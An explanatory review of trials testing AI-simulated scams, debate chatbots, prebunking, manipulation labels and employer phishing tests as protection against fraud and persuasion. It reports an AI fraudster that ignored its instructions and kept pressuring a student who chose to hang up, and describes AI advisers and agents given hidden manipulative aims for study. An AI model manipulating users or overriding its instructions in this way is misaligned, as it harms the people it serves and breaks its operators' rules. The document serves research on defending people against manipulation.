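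The researchers point out that 92 per cent of the students had already had some anti-fraud education, which left less room for improvement. The difference was not significant for any single type of fraud, but the students who had practised averaged slightly more on all ten, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. Ten results in the same direction would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, so there was probably a real difference between the groups.

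The spread of the scores suggests one reason the simulation helped. The readers' scores varied much more than those of the students who practised, with a standard deviation of 6.76 against 4.59, and the same was true for nine of the ten types of fraud. This would happen if most readers learned about as much as those who practised, while a minority skimmed the article and did badly. In an online study, an article is easier to skim than a conversation that waits for a reply. One student told the researchers that with a flyer or video, "I glance at it and feel like I got the point". If this explanation is right, the simulation helped mainly by holding people's attention. That is useful, but an ordinary quiz might hold their attention too.

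The article was also a weak comparison for the AI. The sample that Yuan and colleagues print opens with national police operations and crime statistics before it describes the fraud, and it gives no advice on what to do. The AI ended with specific advice, such as hanging up and calling the official customer service number.

Dropout may have biased the comparison too. Of the 1,095 people who opened the study, 846 finished, and the simulation group had 64 fewer people than the reading group. If the study platform assigned people to the groups with equal probability, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time, though Yuan and colleagues describe dropout as similar in both. Students who found the simulation tedious or upsetting may have left, and they might have scored lower.

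The students who practised also rated their own ability to detect fraud at 4.34 out of 5 and agreed that the simulation was better than traditional teaching. The readers weren't asked these questions, so the ratings can't show that the simulation raised confidence more than an article would have. Deng and colleagues asked all four of their groups about confidence and found no significant differences. Practice therefore improved the older adults' scores without making them noticeably more confident, which is reassuring because fraud training shouldn't make people overconfident.

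### A debate before the misinformation

For Szabó and colleagues' trial, the table shows the average changes in people's certainty of the true belief, on McGuire's 15-point scale.

| Preparation | Change after the preparation | Change after the essay | Change from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
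| Debating the chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The essay lowered participants' certainty by half a point when they had debated the chatbot first, compared with more than two points when they had no preparation. This is the trial's most favourable result, but the overall test for differences among the four conditions was not significant (p = .09). In pairwise comparisons, the chatbot protected certainty significantly better than no preparation (p = .001), but not significantly better than reading (p = .07) or writing (p = .08).

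To account for some people being easier to persuade than others, the researchers then compared each person's fall in certainty after each kind of preparation with their fall after none. In pairwise comparisons, the chatbot now beat both reading and writing, but the overall test was again far from significant (p = .64). The researchers also used a mixed model to account for differences between people and between topics, and found no reliable benefit from any preparation. The estimated advantage over no preparation was 0.32 points for the chatbot (p = .393) and 0.45 points for reading (p = .242).

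The table's figures are also inconsistent. The first two columns should add up to the third, because those two steps make up the change from start to finish. Without preparation, they nearly do. For the chatbot, they add up to a fall of 0.26 points, but the table reports a fall of 1.35. For reading, they add up to a fall of 1.51, but the table reports 0.54.

The most likely reason is that the researchers removed outliers before the analysis, and different people dropped out of different columns. Their rule discards scores that lie far outside the range of the middle half. If most people held firm after debating the chatbot, the rule would discard the few who changed their minds sharply, who are the people the chatbot failed to protect. Changes after the essay varied less than half as much in the chatbot condition as they did without preparation, which fits this explanation. The mixed model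 also fits, since it implies that certainty fell by about 1.4 points after the chatbot and 1.3 after reading. The published averages can't show whether the explanation is right, but the team has released its data, so somebody else could check.

People who had simply read the supporting essay lost the least certainty from start to finish, although no two conditions differed significantly on this measure either. This essay was a stronger comparison than Yuan and colleagues' article because the researchers had written it to cover the same four points that the misinformation would attack, without mentioning the misinformation.

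Szabó and colleagues conclude that debating a chatbot is a valid alternative to the older methods and that its advantage over them is "nuanced". Their university announced in a press release (University of Oulu, *Research*, May 2026) that the chatbot had increased resilience more effectively than either reading or writing, but only one of the paper's analyses found this.

### When the right answer is to hang up

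The two fraud simulations handled reluctant users in opposite ways, and both ways caused trouble.

In ROLESafe, experiencers held 66 conversations with the AI scammer. In 29 of them the user showed so little interest that the AI stopped pushing, and in 13 more the user broke off suddenly. As a result, experiencers met all three signs of fraud in only 35 per cent of their conversations, compared with 90 per cent for helpers. The average chat with the scammer lasted three minutes. One participant liked that the AI "won't keep chasing you" as a real scammer would. But people who spotted the fraud at once and left, as they should, saw the least of what the lesson was meant to teach.

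Yuan and colleagues wanted at least five exchanges and told their AI to keep hesitant students talking. In their published sample conversation, a student picks the option to express disbelief and hang up. The fraudster replies, "Please don't hang up just yet," and warns that bad credit could stop the student from getting a home or car loan. After several more turns, the AI congratulates the student on not being deceived and advises them to hang up immediately on such calls. Under the researchers' rules, a refusal should have ended the simulation, so the AI may simply have broken its instructions.

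This matters more than an ordinary software fault because it can teach the student the wrong habit. If Maria tries to end a practice call and the caller carries on, she practises arguing with a fraudster instead of hanging up, which is the one habit that would protect her from any of them. A better design would let the call end, tell her she was right to end it, and then show her what the caller would have tried next.

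People may also behave differently in a simulation than they would outside it. One student said they would just hang up on a real call, but in the simulation they kept going to see how the scammer would respond, and were fooled. Only two of the 15 students the researchers interviewed were fooled, including this one. If people learn by being fooled, as Komissarov argued, most of the interviewed students missed that lesson. Yuan and colleagues didn't report whether the students who fell for the scam went on to do better or worse on the test.

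### Was it the attack, or the time, practice and feedback?

The table sets out the main differences between the trials.

| | Deng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Szabó and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 144 older adults | 846 students | 61 adults, who each tried everything |
| The AI's part | A scammer, or a victim asking for help | A scammer with a face and voice | An opponent who turns into a helper |
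| Comparison | Reading alone, or reading and then watching | An official article | Reading, writing or nothing |
| Feedback after or during practice | None described | Explanation, score and advice | Praise and guidance |
| What the test measured | Signs found in a scam conversation | Answers to questions about fraud | Certainty of a true belief |
| Result straight afterwards | Experiencers and helpers beat readers | Practice beat reading, d = 0.15 | Chatbot beat no preparation in some analyses |
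| Later test | No significant difference after a month | None | None |

In every trial, the people who faced the AI got several things that the comparison group did not. Rehearsal might work through threat, as inoculation theory holds, but people might also do better because they spent longer on the subject, answered questions instead of reading, or got feedback on their mistakes.

Extra time spent on the topic is the simplest alternative explanation for the ROLESafe results. Experiencers spent about six minutes longer learning about fraud than readers did, and helpers spent about eleven minutes longer. Both groups also saw the signs of fraud a second time, shortly before being tested on them. A second look at the reading material might also have helped.

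The observers offer a partial check, because they also saw the signs again but nobody attacked them. Experiencers did not score significantly higher than observers, and they scored no higher than helpers, who had the highest average. The trial gives no evidence that facing a scammer teaches people more than watching one or advising a victim. With 33 to 40 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the experiencers were at a disadvantage because so many of them left early.

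The helpers plausibly succeeded because they had to produce the refutation themselves, as in AARP's telemarketing experiment. Vague advice such as "don't trust it" did not convince the AI victim, so helpers had to explain what was wrong with the offer. They did this without anyone manipulating them. Some participants also enjoyed being useful, though others were disappointed when the victim would not listen.

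The main problem with Yuan and colleagues' trial is that only the students who had faced the fraudster received an explanation and advice before everybody took a test on fraud. Those last few minutes of feedback could account for all of the small gain. In Leder and colleagues' studies of *Bad News*, feedback accounted for much of what players learned, and an AI could give the same feedback on a scam message that it had only shown to the student. Feedback can't be the only effective part, since Deng and colleagues describe none after the chats in their trial, and the participants who chatted with the scammer still did better than the readers. But extra time and practice could explain that difference.

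Szabó and colleagues chose not to compare their chatbot with one that only talked about the subject. They reasoned that conversation is part of how their method works, so removing its effect would understate the benefit. That makes sense for deciding whether to use the chatbot at all, but it leaves open whether the chatbot needs to argue against the user, since a friendly tutor might teach just as much.

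Their chatbot was an odd attacker. One participant complained that it "seemed to change its position", and the researchers accept that its obvious helpfulness made its attacks less threatening. They suggest using two chatbots, one to attack the belief and one to help the user defend it. Until someone tries this, the trial is better evidence about guided debate than about facing a determined manipulator.

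None of the three trials can show whether the attack itself helped people. A fairer experiment would give every group the same amount of time and the same explanation at the end. One group would face the AI scammer, another would advise an AI victim, and a third would go through a recorded scam with an AI tutor. If the people who faced the scammer did best, the attack itself would be the likely reason.

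### False alarms and a second test

Deng and colleagues included no honest conversations in their tests. They explain that they wanted to know whether people could spot particular signs of fraud, and that telling honest offers from dishonest ones is a different skill. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the tests can't show whether the practice made people suspicious of everyone, as *Bad News* sometimes did.

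The interviews contain one hint that this kind of practice might make people distrust innocent people. The AI victim was the only innocent character participants talked to, and some of those playing helpers took it for a fraudster. One told it, "I don't know, I won't get involved." Another kept insisting that it was a scammer after the researchers had repeatedly explained that it wasn't. The suspicion is understandable because the victim was repeating a scammer's promises, but a friend who has fallen for a fraud will sound much the same when asking for help.

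In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) describe a pilot study in India of a game that teaches scammers' techniques. They measured how well players could discern scams. The game is not a live attack by an AI, but the same kind of measure would suit a test of such attacks.

About a month after the ROLESafe sessions, 84 of the participants took another test with new scam conversations. The scores of the experiencers, helpers and observers had hardly changed, so there was little sign that they had forgotten what they had practised. The readers' scores had risen slightly, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Similarly, the gap in PERIL's study narrowed because the comparison group improved.

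Only 17 experiencers and 19 readers came back for the follow-up, so it could have missed a useful difference between them. About three-quarters of the helpers returned but only about half of each other group, and the people who chose to return may have been the keenest. Everyone had also taken a test straight after the first session, which may have helped keep scores steady, as it did in Capewell and colleagues' experiments.

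### Other attempts

Beyond these trials, there is little evidence on practice against an AI. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025), which is typical of the early work, describes a system that simulates scam conversations, but its designers had not yet tested whether users learned to identify scams.

Rehearsal can also be reversed, so that the learner plays the attacker. *Debiasing the Influence of Demographic and Appearance Cues in Social Engineering* (2025) tested whether playing a social engineer, someone who tricks people into giving away information or access, would teach participants how a stranger's apparent age, sex or looks can sway their trust. It reports negative results. The exercise differs too much from a simulated scam call to be strong evidence against using one, but it suggests that acting out a manipulation doesn't automatically teach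 people to resist it.

None of the three main trials compared practice with a simple warning, which would take users far less time. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reported two studies, with 3,208 people in total, in which a general warning about AI persuasion helped people resist a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Smith and colleagues labelled the manipulation during the conversation. A practice attack takes more of the user's time than a warning or a label and also exposes them to manipulation, so it would need to protect them noticeably better to be worth using.

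## Can AI protect people without a rehearsal?

AI can also help people resist manipulation without rehearsing it on them. It can write an ordinary prebunking message, teach people how AI models become persuasive, or point out manipulation as it happens. Four studies from 2026 tested methods like these.

### Answering election rumours in advance

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written prebunking on 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. It used rumours that were actually circulating, some about non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada and others about dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls.

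The AI model GPT-4o wrote articles answering the rumours. The researchers gave the same material to a chatbot, which followed a script. It raised each rumour, explained what was wrong with it and asked for the voter's reaction, but never argued for the rumour. A comparison group read or chatted about other voting topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

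The table shows the effect of prebunking on ratings from 0 to 10, for both formats together.

| Rating | Effect straight afterwards | Effect about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour the AI had answered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in a rumour on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The effects on belief were small, but they lasted through a tense election, and at first they were about the same size for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The gain in confidence was harder to detect after the election because the result changed people's confidence much more. Republicans, whose candidate had won, became far more confident that the count was accurate.

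Linegar and colleagues take the effect on the other topic as a sign of broader resistance. But both topics concern ineligible names on the voter rolls, and the chatbot could also draw on official facts about election security. The study included no true reports of election problems, so we can't tell whether people got better at distinguishing true reports from false ones. The rise in confidence suggests that people had not simply become cynical, although they may have become more willing to dismiss any complaint about an election.

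The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. In a simple analysis, the article lowered belief in the rumour it answered by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot had a larger estimated effect on confidence in the election (0.20 against 0.02), but this could easily be due to chance. The article groups had only 624 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate advantage for either format.

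The chatbot may have performed weakly because many people barely used it. Of those assigned to a chat, 31 per cent sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers excluded people who had hardly looked at their article or chat, the effect on belief grew from 0.32 to 0.46 points, though people who engage may also be easier to convince.

This chatbot is like the friendly tutor missing from the rehearsal trials. Given its results, designers have little reason to assume that a conversation teaches more than a page of text, at least when the aim is to answer a known falsehood. An AI can also write that page within minutes of a new rumour. In earlier work, the same team found no evidence that AI-written prebunking articles were less effective than human-written ones, and PERIL's viewers similarly learned equally well from an AI presenter.

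### Playing the part of a model

Nobody can write an answer in advance to a manipulative message they have not foreseen. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more general lesson. Their tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has users play an AI language model in training. Users first predict the next word in a sentence, then imitate example answers, and finally pick the better of two acceptable answers to earn a reward. A score shows how well the "model" is learning.

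The tutorial includes examples of manipulative language, and in one exercise the user produces persuasive messages about losing weight. These parts resemble *Bad News*, but most of the tutorial explains how models come to write as they do.

In the trial, 274 Americans either used LLMimic or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while favouring certain "featured" hotels. The money was not real, but the researchers asked participants to act as if it were.

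| AI agent | Success rate after the video | Success rate after LLMimic | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% | 69.2% | 6.7 points |
| Malicious request | 32.4% | 26.2% | 6.2 points |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% | 44.7% | 15.3 points |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% | 11.2 points |

Fan and colleagues report that LLMimic reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent. Odds are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who did not, so this does not mean that the agents persuaded 42 per cent fewer people. After the video, 79 people gave in and 54 did not, so the odds were 79 ÷ 54, or 1.46. After LLMimic, they were 68 ÷ 73, or 0.93. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.64. Adjusting for things like education and experience with AI lowers it to 0.58, which is a 42 per cent reduction.

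That is a moderate effect, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.3, but it is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.96, and 1 would mean no effect. Without the adjustment, the difference between 59.4 and 48.2 per cent falls just short of statistical significance.

LLMimic reduced the charity's success about as much as the swindler's, and it reduced the hotel agent's the most. If it had improved discernment, it should have protected people most from the swindler's malicious request. None of the three reductions was significant by itself, so their order may be due to chance. But these decisions show no sign of improved discernment, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance to persuasion.

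They see more encouraging signs in the amounts people paid. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than the comparison group did (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the malicious agent ($43 against $61). However, only 11 people in each group paid the malicious agent, which is too few to support a conclusion.

LLMimic users, who had just had a lesson on AI persuasion, followed the hotel agent's recommendation less often. They were also more likely to feel that the agent had given them enough information, which the researchers count as a rating of truthfulness. The higher rating is a doubtful success, because the agent was steering them. An AI classified 23 per cent of the agent's sentences as presenting information in a biased way and 15 per cent as appealing to scarcity.

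It is also unclear why LLMimic worked. Users rated their knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The researchers tested everyone in the same session, so we don't know how long the resistance lasts.

### Labels on a manipulative adviser

Labels that appear during a conversation avoid a weakness of lessons, which are useful only if people remember them when they need them. Smith and colleagues tested such labels in a system called DISARM, with 488 people who asked an AI for advice. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

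After the AI's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and its aim. The other 250 people talked to the same AI without labels.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people without labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, while people with labels moved 3.3 points, a difference of d = 0.50. Yuan and colleagues found a much smaller effect, 0.15, for practice with an AI fraudster, but they compared practice with reading an article, whereas Smith and colleagues compared labels with no protection. People also gave their final ratings immediately after a conversation in which the labels had been on the screen.

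The labels had another advantage that they would not have in ordinary use, where manipulators will not share their plans. Before each reply, the AI had to plan which tactic and hidden aim it would use, if any, and DISARM took its labels from that plan.

Smith and colleagues also tried using an AI classifier to infer the labels from the text of the replies. They measured its agreement with human judges using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The classifier scored between 0.01 and 0.11. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49. A better classifier would therefore solve only part of the problem, because people also disagree about which replies are manipulative and in what way.

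Nobody in the trial talked to an honest adviser, so we can't tell whether the labels helped people separate good advice from bad or whether a warning beside any advice would have put them off. A system that wrongly labelled sound medical or financial advice could do real harm.

Smith and colleagues also didn't test whether people resisted a manipulative AI better once the labels were gone. Seeing the tactics named might teach people to spot them, as an inoculation does. But they might also come to rely on the labels and assume that a reply without one is safe.

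The labels included no advice on how to respond. People went along with the AI in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Smith and colleagues worry that labels could become a "protective honeypot" by making people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave. The trial couldn't test this because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

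One result is especially relevant to rehearsal, where the full explanation usually comes after the attack. At the end of the session, the researchers told everyone about the AI's hidden aim. Among people who had seen no labels, willingness to act on the AI's advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. Among people who had seen labels, it fell from 3.23 to 2.81. Even after learning about the manipulation, the people without labels were still more willing to act on the advice than those with labels. The explanation revealed the AI's aim but didn't answer its individual claims, and McGuire's experiment suggests that people need those answers too.

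### What happened to trust in AI

Smith and colleagues also asked people what they thought of AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after learning about the hidden aim. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Opinion of AI assistants | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful and competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 (not significant) | 4.61 → 4.18 |
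| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking it | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Trust fell in both groups. The fall was reliably larger among people who had seen labels on only one measure, the belief that AI has users' best interests in mind. Labels therefore account for only a little of the decline, and most of it probably comes from dealing with a manipulative AI and then finding out that it was manipulative. A rehearsal puts every user through the same experience, so designers should expect it to lower trust too.

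Some of this decline may be healthy if it means people are less willing to act on AI advice without checking it. But if they also find AI advice less useful in general, they may ignore good advice from an honest assistant. The researchers deliberately gave this AI a harmful aim, so one conversation with it is weak evidence of how far people should trust other assistants.

Trust can also fall without any attack. In Fan and colleagues' trial, it dropped by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale after LLMimic, and by nearly as much after the video on the history of AI. The researchers suggest this happened because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. To find out how much distrust a rehearsal causes, a trial would need to compare the rehearsal with a lesson that covers the same facts.

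### Warnings during a phone call

Live warnings may be more practical against common frauds that follow a script. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, trained a small AI model on transcripts of 571 Korean phone scams in which fraudsters posed as prosecutors, along with conversations in which a genuine police officer summoned somebody. The model distinguished scams from genuine calls with 98 per cent accuracy.

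This is far better than Smith and colleagues' classifier managed, probably because the task was much narrower. Fraudsters who pose as prosecutors tend to say similar things in a similar order, while an adviser can manipulate people in many ways on any subject. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, reached 90 per cent accuracy. Nearly all its mistakes were false alarms and half of the conversations were genuine, so it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the genuine ones. The trained model wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of them.

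The researchers then played a simulated scam call to 98 people, who knew the caller might be a real prosecutor or a fraudster. One group got no warnings, and another got one warning when the caller asked about their finances. For a third group, the AI predicted at each stage what the caller would say next, so listeners could hear the prediction come true. At the end of the call, average suspicion was 4.43 without warnings, 5.63 with one warning and 5.73 with predictions.

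Kim and colleagues tested only about 30 people in each group, so their study can't establish that repeated warnings work better than one well-timed warning. They conclude that a single warning has only a temporary effect, because they found no significant difference between one warning and none. But the warning came only at the fourth of five stages, and from then on the group that received it was almost as suspicious as the group that got predictions throughout.

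Every participant heard a scam, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a false alarm during a genuine call. Participants also rated their suspicion without having to talk to the caller or hang up. Fraudsters could also adapt. Kim and colleagues suggest that a caller might respond to a warning about a fake prosecutor by producing forged court documents.

### How these methods compare with a rehearsal

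None of the four studies compared its method with a rehearsal, and no such trial appears to have been published. The studies also measured different outcomes against different comparison groups, so their effect sizes can't show which method works best. The table therefore compares the methods only in broad terms.

| Method | Main result | Main risk | What the user goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
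| AI-written article or chat | Slightly less belief in false rumours, still detectable a week later | May not help against anything the writers did not foresee | A few minutes of reading or chatting |
| LLMimic | Less persuasion by AI in the same session | Resistance to good requests as well as bad ones | A 15-minute tutorial |
| Labels in an AI chat | Much less movement towards a harmful belief | Wrong labels, and reliance on them | Interruptions, while the manipulation continues |
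| Warnings during a call | More suspicion late in a scam | False alarms, and software that listens to private calls | Interruptions during a real call |
| Rehearsal with an AI fraudster | Better fraud test scores than reading, by a small margin in the larger trial | Distress, distrust and practice in the wrong habits | A simulated attack |

For a known rumour, a short article is hard to improve on, because it takes little of the user's time and doesn't involve a rehearsed attack. For manipulation inside an AI chat, labels have the best evidence so far, but someone has to be able to make them accurate. They also depend on the company that runs the chat, which may not want to label its own product's manipulation.

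Rehearsal makes the most sense where no software monitors the call. If Maria answers an ordinary landline, nothing will flag the caller's false deadline, and of the methods in the table, only a rehearsal would have let her practise hanging up. Among the four studies here, only Fan and colleagues' trial asked people to make a decision about money, and the money was imaginary. A direct comparison would give one group a rehearsal and another a one-page guide to checking callers, then test some weeks later how many people in each group hang up on a fraudster and how many still take a genuine call from the bank.

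## What do simulated phishing attacks show about training by deception?

Employers already train people by deceiving them, and on a far larger scale than any AI rehearsal. Companies, hospitals and universities regularly send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. The emails arrive during the working day, when staff aren't expecting to be judged, so the results are better evidence of everyday behaviour than those of a rating exercise.

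### The lure, the click and the lesson

Security trainers call the method embedded training. An employee receives an email that imitates an attack, such as a notice that her account is locked. If she clicks the link, she sees a web page explaining that the email was a test and how to spot the next one. If she ignores the email, she gets no lesson. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake, which is close to Komissarov's view that people learn from being fooled.

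In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The trial covered 19,789 employees and used ten different fake emails in eight monthly campaigns in 2023. Employees in four of the groups got a lesson if they clicked. Each group's lesson was either a fixed page of tips or a question-and-answer exercise, and was either general or based on the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group got an ordinary error page, so its members never learned that they had been fooled.

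The odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower in the groups with lessons, and the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. Averaged across the ten emails, the click rate was about 13.8 per cent without lessons and 12.0 per cent with them. The table shows five of the ten emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no lesson | Clicked, four groups with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
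| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. Across all five groups, 1.82 per cent of recipients clicked on the password email and 30.8 per cent on the one about vacations. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report a fall of 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues suspect that this is why training looked so effective in some earlier studies, which had no untrained group.

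The 1.7-point figure understates the effect of a lesson on the people who saw one, because staff in the four groups got a lesson only after they clicked, and 44 per cent of all staff never clicked. For an employer, though, the average across the whole staff matters more.

### Why "more than half clicked" does not mean that people got worse

In the first month, 9.7 per cent of staff clicked, and after eight months 56 per cent had clicked at least once. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, presents this as more employees falling for the emails over time. The trade publication HR Dive went further and reported that employees became more likely to fall for them.

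The 56 per cent is a running total of staff who had clicked at least once, so it could only rise. If exactly 10 per cent of staff clicked every month, and each month's clicks were independent of earlier ones, the total after eight months would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, which is close to the actual figure. The total also includes people who got no lessons, so it can't show what effect the lessons had.

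Embedded training teaches only the people who fall for a fake email, about a tenth of the staff in a typical campaign. But passing one test is poor evidence that someone needs no teaching, since hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then fell for the eighth.

### A lesson that few people read

People who did get a lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of visits to a lesson page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of the lessons. They completed repeat lessons about as often as first ones, so boredom with the programme doesn't seem to explain this.

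People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on later simulated phishing emails than people who had received one without finishing it. The lesson may have taught them something, or they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because finishing a page of tips brought no similar benefit. But finishing the lesson meant answering every question, while finishing the page only meant scrolling down and pressing a button, so the people who finished the lesson may still have been more careful.

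An earlier study suggests that the lesson's content hardly matters. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who entered their password on the fake site saw a lesson page at once. Others got a stern email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The table covers people who had failed at least once and had at least one test left.

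| What followed a failure | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page at once | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Stern email the next day | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Lesson page and stern email | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Invitation to a lesson the next day | 13.7% | 0.0% |

Each group in the table had only about 130 to 150 people, so the last column reflects only a handful of them. Still, the stern email worked at least as well as the lesson, although it taught nothing about phishing. In interviews, most people who had failed said they had closed the lesson page without reading it, and the few who read it said they already knew the rules. They had clicked because they were rushing through their mail. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder to be careful. Copying in the manager may also have helped, and the study can't separate the two effects.

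The next-day lesson did no worse than the immediate one, which is a problem for the theory of the teachable moment. However, supervisors made sure that people took the next-day lesson, so timing wasn't the only difference between the two.

### When training went with more clicks

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, had already reported a more worrying result. Over 15 months, they sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company. Half the employees were randomly assigned to see a lesson page after falling for one. That half took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half. These are roughly 4.6 and 3.7 per cent of the emails sent to each half. The lessons thus raised the rate of dangerous actions by about one percentage point, which is of the same order as the benefit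 in San Diego.

One possible reason is a false sense of security. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the lesson page, 43 per cent agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this evidence is only suggestive. But in the interviews for the 2024 paper, one employee had mistaken the page for a protective feature built by the IT department.

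A much simpler measure, a short warning at the top of the email, worked well in the same trial. Staff clicked 3,964 times on emails without the warning and 1,427 times on the same emails with it. However, the company put warnings only on its fake emails, so staff never saw a false alarm.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, offer another explanation for harm, which they call emboldening: someone who clicks and sees a friendly page learns that clicking has no consequences. Their data come from 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020 at a university with 19,341 staff. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 per cent clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, they estimate that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time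 by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The increase was largest, at about 11 points, when the next email used identical tactics, and was about 4 points when the tactics were entirely different. If people had learned to recognise a tactic, the increase should have been smallest when they saw that tactic again.

The idea that the lessons emboldened people remains a guess, because everyone who clicked got one. With no comparison group that clicked but got no lesson, the study can't show whether the effect came from the lesson, the click, or whatever made people click. The evidence on better lessons is also confounded. The increase almost vanished after pages that explained which feelings or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and urged people to report such emails. But the university used that kind of explanation only after emails that played on curiosity, and repeat clicking was rarer after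 those emails in general.

### Lures written by AI

All of these trials used emails from templates or human writers. AI can now add personal details to each email at very little cost. To test how much this helps an attacker, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked working adults to judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to the recipient's colleagues and shared projects. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28 per cent with each extra level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. As detail increased, fewer of those who would not click said they would report the email and more said they would just delete it, which leaves their colleagues unprotected.

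Participants knew that the emails were simulated, and what people say they would do is only a rough guide to what they do at work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly found that the more personal AI-written emails were, the less suspicious people found them. Neither study trained anyone, and no published trial appears to have tested whether embedded training helps against such emails. Tips about clumsy wording and generic greetings are unlikely to help much.

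An employer could generate personalized lures for its tests as well. A test that uses a colleague's name would be more realistic, but it would also give staff a reason to doubt the next real message from that colleague.

### The bonus that did not exist

On 14 December 2020, employees of GoDaddy, an American company that registers web addresses, received an email promising a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in their details by that Friday. Two days after the email, the company's security chief told about 500 of them that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake their training. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020), which broke the story, notes that GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year. According to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing* (2020),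 workers had already heard that there would be no bonus.

GoDaddy apologised. In a statement to the news agency AFP, carried by NDTV, it conceded that it needed to "be more sensitive to our employees" but defended the test as an imitation of real attacks. But the sender's address was at GoDaddy's own domain, so employees who checked it, as security training recommends, would have found nothing wrong. Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company, had made a similar mistake three months earlier when it promised employees $5,000 to $10,000 in a phishing test, and it also apologised.

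Cases like these make the news because they are unusually cruel, so they are a poor guide to how staff normally react. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 408 employees of a manufacturer immediately after an unannounced test. Those who had clicked said they felt more stressed, and less confident in dealing with phishing, than those who had reported the email. Most people in both groups still thought the campaign was a good thing. Nobody had measured stress before the test, so the difference may partly reflect stressed people being more likely to click. Only about one in twenty eligible employees answered, so the survey may have missed the angriest or the most indifferent.

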